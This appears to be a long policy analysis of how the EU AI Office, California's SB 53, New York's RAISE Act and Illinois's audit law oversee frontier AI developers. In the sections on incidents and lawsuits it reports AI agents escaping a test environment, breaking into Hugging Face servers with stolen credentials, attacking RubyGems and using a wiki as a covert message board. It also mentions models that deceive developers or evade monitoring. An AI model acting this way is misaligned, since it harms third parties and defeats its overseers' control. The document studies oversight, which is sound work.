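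The companies in the other group had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq. The Commission asked them for the summary and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. Such a request is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary, but checking whether the summary is accurate would be much harder.

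### What followed

The duty to report serious incidents had a first test in the autumn. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before they confirmed it. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether the company reported on time or whether the Office is enforcing the deadline.

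On 11 September, researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a platform for software developers. The same day, Regnier told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely on what developers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those that had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

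By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could compel it, so the tests may depend more on cooperation than on Article 92. By early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a formal evaluation under that article, a corrective measure or a fine against a model developer. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of whether the Office will use its stronger powers.

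### Who does the checking

The Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the unit divided its staff equally among the ten or so companies that received safety questions, each company would get about four people. They would have to read the company's model and incident reports, follow up its answers and perhaps test a new model several times a year.

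The think tank Pour Demain considers the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office's current total of 140 isn't comparable, because it includes staff who do other work, such as supervising some AI systems on very large online platforms. The safety unit is a closer comparison, though other units also work on these models. Virkkunen said that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that the work needs great expertise and enough time.

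The Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Panel can warn the Office about a systemic risk, prompt a request for information and supply evaluators, but it is advisory and its members can't replace permanent staff. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. He will support its model testing.

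Tips from outside could help the Office's small staff decide what to investigate. People who work with a developer can report possible violations anonymously through a whistleblower tool. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a dedicated channel of this kind for employees. Companies that build products on a model have a separate channel, but they must identify themselves and support their complaints with evidence, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a company may notice missing documentation or a change in the model's behaviour, but it is unlikely to know whether the developer ran a dangerous-capability test on time. It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. A third tool lets any person or company complain about AI systems that the Office supervises.

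Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, as Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). A resident team could notice a late test in the week it happened, whereas the Office's current powers mostly let it reconstruct events afterwards. But placing two people at each of ten companies would take up half of the current safety unit's staff, and these staff might grow close to the people they were meant to check. Access under Article 92 is also time-limited and tied to a particular evaluation, so a permanent presence would probably require the developer's consent or a new law.

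### Whose criteria?

Even with better access, the Office would still have to settle what to measure developers against. Martino Lena argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies largely decide for themselves what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals in some tests of dangerous capabilities as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks.

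That choice is cautious, but another company could make the opposite one. Suppose a model answers 41 of the 100 nerve-agent questions correctly, refuses 30 and gets 29 wrong. If refusals count as successes, it scores 71 and exceeds the invented developer's limit of 60. If they count as failures, it scores 41 and the company can release it. An inspector with full access to the logs would find nothing false in either score.

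Martino Lena wants the Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development where companies make such judgements, and to require each company to explain its choices. Regulators could then compare developers and question the outliers. This seems worthwhile, but the Office would still need another way to decide which choices are acceptable.

Her criticism applies more to routine checks under the Code than to the Office's strongest powers. When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, it can choose its own tests. Under Article 93, it then asks whether the results raise serious concern about a systemic risk, so the Office could reject a company's own limit as too weak even if the company had stayed within it. The Office would have to defend that judgement without an agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable, which may make it reluctant to try.

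### Does the Office make a private auditor unnecessary?

There is a good case that the AI Office's powers make mandatory independent audits unnecessary. The Office can fine a company for lying, demand its model weights or take its model off the market, and a private auditor can do none of these. The Office doesn't depend on the developer for fees, and if it lacks a skill it can appoint an outside expert who answers to the Commission. An additional auditor would need access to the same secrets and might hire the scarce specialists that the Office needs. On this view, governments should strengthen the regulator instead of requiring audits.

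The case for keeping an auditor is that an annual audit takes place even when nobody has complained or suspects a problem. The Office can also send requests without suspicion, but it has to know what to ask for, and a complete and plausible set of false documents may give it no reason to look further. Testing the model wouldn't necessarily expose the deception either. It could show that the model is dangerous, but not that staff ran a test a week after release or that a manager overruled them.

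To check whether a company followed its safety framework, an auditor would sample release records and interview staff. The Office can demand the records, but according to Mondaq, it can interview people and inspect premises only for AI systems in its exclusive competence, not for models themselves. Those systems include products that a developer builds on its own model, so the Office might find evidence about a model indirectly, by inspecting a chatbot built on it.

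Both answers therefore depend on how the Office uses its staff. The Act would let the Office demand release records from every frontier developer each year and test the most advanced models without waiting for a scandal. If it did so regularly, a private audit would mainly add staff interviews and a second opinion. But the safety unit has only about 40 people, so the Office will probably have to choose which companies to examine closely. An audit requirement would subject the others to some scrutiny.

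## California and New York: published safety frameworks and how developers have kept to them

California and New York give regulators a smaller role than the EU does and rely more on the public to check developers. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare a framework with what the company does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so the evidence on how developers behave under such laws comes from California.

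### Who must publish what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

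Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

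A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, and how it uses outsiders to assess risks. The law doesn't require it to use outsiders, so a company could probably comply by writing that it consults them when its executives see a need.

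With each new or substantially modified model, large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information is enough. The report is much less detailed than the EU's model report, but it is public from the start. A company may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years.

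Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries could give the state an early warning, because developers may use a model internally before they release it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

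SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or the kind of harm that makes a risk catastrophic. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Published accounts describe stolen credentials and a newly discovered software flaw, but no injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if it fell into the fourth category. The EU's Code, by contrast, has a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

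New York's law closely tracks California's but differs in a few important ways (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York will charge large developers to fund oversight (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). A new state office will also be able to make rules under the act (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That power could matter a good deal, because the office might be able to make vague duties more precise without a new statute. The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

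| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes, for employees | None in the final act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, by Morrison Foerster's account |

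### How a company's own rules become binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it has published and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for either breach.

If the hypothetical developer ran its nerve-agent test a week late, it would have failed to comply with its framework. If it published a score of 41 when its logs recorded 55, it would have made a false statement, even though both scores are under its limit of 60. If its limit were 95 instead, it could release a very dangerous model without violating its framework or making a false statement.

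The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape liability for saying that it had complied, but still be liable for not complying. A court would first have to interpret the framework, whose wording the company chose.

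The company can also change the wording of its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could relax a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and tell the public nearly a month later. It couldn't claim in the meantime that it had met the old rule, but outsiders would be checking the release against a text that no longer applied.

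None of this gives an outsider access to the company's logs, so SB 53 relies partly on employees to report violations. It protects those who tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Legislators removed contractors from these protections late in the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis.

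### The audits that legislators dropped

SB 53 grew out of a broader Californian bill, SB 1047. An early version, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required developers to send annual certification reports to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed them and published summaries. The version that legislators passed in August 2024 went further and required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

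Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't single out the audits. He then convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy, and legislators drew on its recommendations for SB 53.

A version of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 would also have required annual independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement on 5 September, a little over three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Other late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and moved assessments of internal use out of public view. In the act's findings, legislators argue that developers' voluntary reporting is too inconsistent and that mandatory reporting would help the government and the public. They give no reason there for leaving out audits. In *AI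 companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher attributes the omission to politics, since legislators had to build on what the industry already did to pass anything. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included a third-party audit, but the final act omits it, according to MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators addressed her concerns in *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which she signed on 27 March 2026.

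Hochul objected to the bill's obligations in general, so her objection is little evidence of what she thought of audits. Both states dropped annual audits without having tried them, and Illinois has since adopted that kind of audit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that this classification required.

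OpenAI did add some safeguards. Its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against misuse by customers. The dispute was about other safeguards, meant to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its capabilities.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and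 that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

The critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who both write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed the framework before the release.

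Outsiders learned from documents alone that OpenAI had classified the model as High, what the framework required at that level, and how the company had qualified that requirement in its safety report. They also found OpenAI's acknowledgement, on page 29 of that report, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project had made its accusation by 10 February, within days of the release.

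Outsiders could not establish whether OpenAI had read its framework this way all along or adopted the reading when the model was nearly ready. Dated drafts or minutes of the Safety Advisory Group might settle that. They also could not see how close the model came to long-range autonomy on the substitute tests, or what the internal experts had disagreed about. The accusation is plausible, because a company that has to explain its rule when it releases a model has at least written the rule badly. But whether OpenAI broke the law depends on evidence held only by the company and on how a court interprets the rule.

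California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, hasn't publicly taken a position on the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and as of early December it doesn't appear to have announced any action. After the Hugging Face attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026).

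### Rules that are easier to check, and rules that moved

Gallagher describes three other cases. The Midas Project searched for broken promises, so we can learn from its cases which promises an outsider can check, but not how often developers keep them.

The easiest commitment to check was a numerical limit set by Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, the company published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, though loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

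Google's case was harder to judge. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. Outsiders could see that performance had jumped, but not which model they were using or what the additional evaluations had covered.

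Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says this framework defines levels of risk but doesn't tie binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from the voluntary policy as well. SB 53 didn't prevent this, because it holds a company only to the framework the company published to comply with the law. An audit wouldn't have prevented it either. Gallagher concedes that Anthropic would probably pass a check against its compliance framework, and she argues that audits need substantive standards written by someone other than the company.

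### The state's first lawsuit

California acted against OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation, and his office served a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

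California based its first big case against a frontier developer on general laws much older than SB 53. The suit makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under the law of public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and prosecutors can use it to enforce other statutes.

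SB 53 was meant to make allegations like these possible. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had broken its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, someone reading the company's own records at the time might not have found the problem, no matter how much OpenAI had published.

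According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all of them, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

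The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, though the court might well count violations differently. OpenAI would have more to fear from the other remedies, which include giving up profits and changing how it develops models.

### What the scorecards found

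Individual disputes involve a handful of companies and releases. Researchers have also scored many companies at once, using only what those companies disclose.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and co-authors, uses a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies on public evidence that they kept eight promises made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

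A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Outsiders can't distinguish that company from one with poor security, and publishing more details to solve this problem would be risky.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard, measures openness rather than compliance. It rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the researchers revised the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company.

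Companies tend to publish the results of their evaluations, but they say much less about their methods or the role of third parties, and outsiders often can't reproduce the results. Many also don't report how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and such overlap can inflate scores. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and results, so a company could comply without filling most of these gaps. The index came out in December 2025, just before the law took effect, so it is a baseline for later editions and can't show whether the law has worked.

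According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts contributed to, found that the effects of safety frameworks were still uncertain and that few outsiders had checked whether companies complied with them.

### The defence of disclosure

Supporters of disclosure can point out that it adds little burden, since large developers already wrote frameworks and system cards before SB 53. Like Singer and colleagues, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks companies should work out the technical details while the field is changing so fast. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think this means companies should write the standards that bind them.

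Disclosure also lets many people check, including people no company would have hired. The best evidence is the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, in which a small watchdog, two independent writers and a lawyer at an advocacy group all examined OpenAI's safety report closely without needing permission. An auditor who depended on OpenAI for fees might have accepted the company's reading of an ambiguous sentence, and the public might never have heard about the ambiguity. But volunteers choose what interests them, so they are likely to examine a famous company's flagship model and may overlook a minor update from a less prominent company.

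The strongest argument for publication is that it creates a record the state can enforce. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a voluntary framework and face little more than bad press. Now the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can hold a large developer to its published framework, and the lawsuit over Hugging Face shows that he is willing to use a company's public assurances against it. But the public record wasn't enough to start that case or to complete it. The investigation began only after an attack on another company, and Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding the information he needs to know how many similar incidents there were.

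## Illinois: the first law requiring annual audits of frontier developers

Illinois adopted the annual audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and the largest frontier developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028. Much of the Act copies California's SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. A company that has to comply in California will almost certainly have to comply in Illinois if it offers a model in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). No audit under the Act has taken place yet, so its text is the best evidence of what an audit could achieve.

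### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which largely repeats SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, reports on new models, risks from internal use and false statements.

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits the audit to the section on frameworks. The Act's text supports DLA Piper's reading, so the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the whistleblower protections or the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which are in other sections. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, so an auditor could report a company that ignored its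 own procedure.

The ban on false statements may be the most useful of these duties to audit. In California, a false test score might be discovered only if an employee reported it or the Attorney General demanded the logs, whereas an Illinois auditor would have a reason to compare published scores with the logs every year. It is less certain how many scores the auditor would compare, because the Act doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance. The report must describe whether the company complied, which resembles the positive conclusion of a reasonable assurance engagement, but the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of evidence.

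The Act is also vague about timing. It requires developers to retain an auditor annually, but it doesn't define the period an audit must cover or set a deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor hired that day would have no record of compliance with the framework to examine. The first reports might not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

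### Who can do the audit and what they can see

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The wording doesn't clearly require those experts to work on the audit, so a firm that hired them for an earlier project might qualify and then staff the audit only with accountants.

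Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether large fees from the developer for other work would. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. This rule doesn't stop it from choosing a different auditor the following year.

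Developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. Internal logs and minutes would presumably qualify. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and it doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the model. A developer could cite this omission to keep the auditor from interviewing its employees. The auditor could reply that it must assess whether senior staff have real authority, which is hard to do from documents alone. A developer that obstructed the auditor too much might also face a penalty for failing to have the audit the Act requires.

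Developers may make auditors read material on site and restrict them from taking notes or copying or removing documents, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These limits are reasonable for a file that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards. But auditors normally keep working papers so that others can check how they reached their conclusions, and a firm that can't take notes may struggle to meet the auditing standards the Act requires. To solve this, the auditor could keep its papers in a secure room at the developer's offices. Latham & Watkins advises developers to adapt the security rules they already use for outside testers and write them into the auditor's contract well before 2028.

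### What the report must contain

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any "material deviations", the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
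- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act doesn't set an assurance level, so a careful reader would use the description of the method to judge how much to trust the conclusion.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, first proposed that auditors report "any identified instances of noncompliance", in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May. Her second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, required them to report only material deviations and to judge whether the company had substantially complied overall. Both changes became law. The first version would have revealed more breaches, but it could also have filled reports with minor ones, such as broken web links and missing signatures. The second gives readers a clearer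 conclusion, but the auditor has to decide which breaches are important enough to mention, and the Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material".

### Two developers and their reports

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each release six models in 2028. Both promise that before releasing any model, they will test it on the same 100 questions about making a nerve agent. Alder holds back any model that answers more than 20 correctly, while Birch's limit is 95. Birch tests all six of its models before release. Alder tests five on time, but it tests the sixth four days after release because a product manager brought the launch forward.

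| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the framework | 20 correct answers | 95 correct answers |
| Highest score in 2028 | 17 | 88 |
| Breaches of the framework | One late test | None |
| Likely conclusion | Substantially complied, though a strict auditor might disagree | Substantially complied |
| Deviations in the report | The late test, the reason for it and a recommendation, if the auditor considers it material | None |
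| Possible penalty for breaking the framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None |

Alder's auditor has to decide whether the late test is material, which is difficult. It could excuse the delay because the company tested its other five models on time and the sixth turned out to be well under the limit. But people used the sixth model for four days before anyone knew whether it was safe, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. If the auditor decides that the late test isn't material, it can leave the test out of its report, and the public may never learn about it.

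The penalty clause is stricter than the auditor's standard. It applies to any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the word "substantially", and the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The Attorney General could therefore sue Alder over the late test even if the auditor found that the company had substantially complied.

Birch's report would contain no criticism, although Birch's models contain far more information about nerve agents than Alder's. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the company sets its thresholds, but it doesn't specify the thresholds themselves. The auditor could object if Birch left out one of the ten required topics or ignored a procedure it had promised to follow, but could not object to the limit of 95. The frameworks are public, so anyone who read both would notice the difference between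 20 and 95, but someone who read only the audit reports might conclude that Birch was the safer company.

The assessment of internal controls would partly help with this. It must cover whether the company has appointed senior people to implement its rules and given them enough power. Latham & Watkins expect auditors to look for clear responsibility, adequate resources, board oversight, and procedures for reporting serious problems to senior managers. At Alder, the auditor would ask how a model could be launched without a test. If a product manager can still skip that step, the next untested model might score 30. If Alder has since changed its release software to block any launch without a recorded score, the late test is less worrying.

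At Birch, the auditor might find that the head of safety reports to the head of product, has two staff and can't delay a launch. Birch hasn't broken a rule, because none of its models has come close to 95. The conclusion on compliance therefore wouldn't cover this weakness, but the assessment of controls should. Investors and regulators would want to know about it before Birch trained a model that scored 96.

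They still couldn't learn from the assessment whether 95 is a sensible limit. DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't define internal controls, and reads the clause as concerning how the company implements its framework. If Birch gave its head of safety a large staff and the power to stop any launch, the auditor would praise its controls even if the limit they enforced was dangerously high.

### Who sees the report

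Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers most of the Act. The state doesn't automatically receive more of the report than the public does.

The first amendment would have let both offices see the report on request with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the second, which became law, the developer can also redact the copy it gives them to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to the full text. But the Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that the drafters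 expected officials to obtain one occasionally. The Attorney General could presumably demand the full report during an investigation, and the developer must keep it while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The developer, not the auditor, decides what to redact and must publish the summary. It must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Alder would find it hard to argue that the date of a late test was a trade secret. If it removed the date and claimed full compliance in its summary, it would risk breaking the ban on false statements.

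### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the audit and framework rules. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. DLA Piper and Latham & Watkins say New York allows the same increase for repeat violations, but Morrison Foerster says the amended New York act caps penalties at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

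The Act doesn't penalize auditors for careless work. It also doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't. But if Alder's next report described another late test, the Attorney General could seek the higher penalty, and Alder could hardly claim it hadn't known about the problem.

### How the bill passed

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois legislators passed SB 315 only 16 days after its AI text first appeared. The bill had been stalled since April 2025, and on 11 May 2026 Edly-Allen replaced its entire text with her AI proposal. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House followed 110 to 0 on 27 May. Both Democrats and Republicans sponsored it.

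Edly-Allen said the law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Before signing the bill, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

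Anthropic and OpenAI, which will both have to pay for audits, supported the bill. Anthropic claims to have been the first AI lab to do so, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's policy spokesman, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that "clear expectations around safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability matter" as AI systems become more capable.

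OpenAI's support surprised people who had followed another Illinois bill that spring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI in April backed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lehane later told WIRED that OpenAI's blanket support had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. This is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report, which describes the bill as a liability shield.

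OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to support SB 315. It already publishes a framework and system cards, so the audit is the main new expense, and its largest rivals would have to pay for one too. The final bill also let developers restrict what auditors could copy and what the state could read. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the audits will be demanding, though its stated reasons may still have been sincere.

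### The objections

Most of the industry's lobbying groups opposed the bill, mainly because of the audit requirement. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade association, told a House committee in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that Illinois was ordering companies to get audits for which neither auditors nor written standards exist. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network told legislators that no US company is accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). A representative of the Secure AI Project, which supports such audits, replied that there are ways to do them.

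SB 315 mostly requires a compliance audit, for which the Act and the company's framework supply most of the criteria. The lack of an agreed safety standard is therefore a weaker objection to this part of the audit than to the assessment of internal controls, where auditors could reasonably disagree about how much power a head of safety needs.

Auditors are also scarce, and the Act doesn't exempt developers that can't find one. The second amendment did delay the first audits by a year, to 2028. Latham & Watkins suggest that developers consider cybersecurity auditors, who would have to learn about frontier models in the meantime. The Act doesn't direct any state body to write audit standards or license auditors before the deadline.

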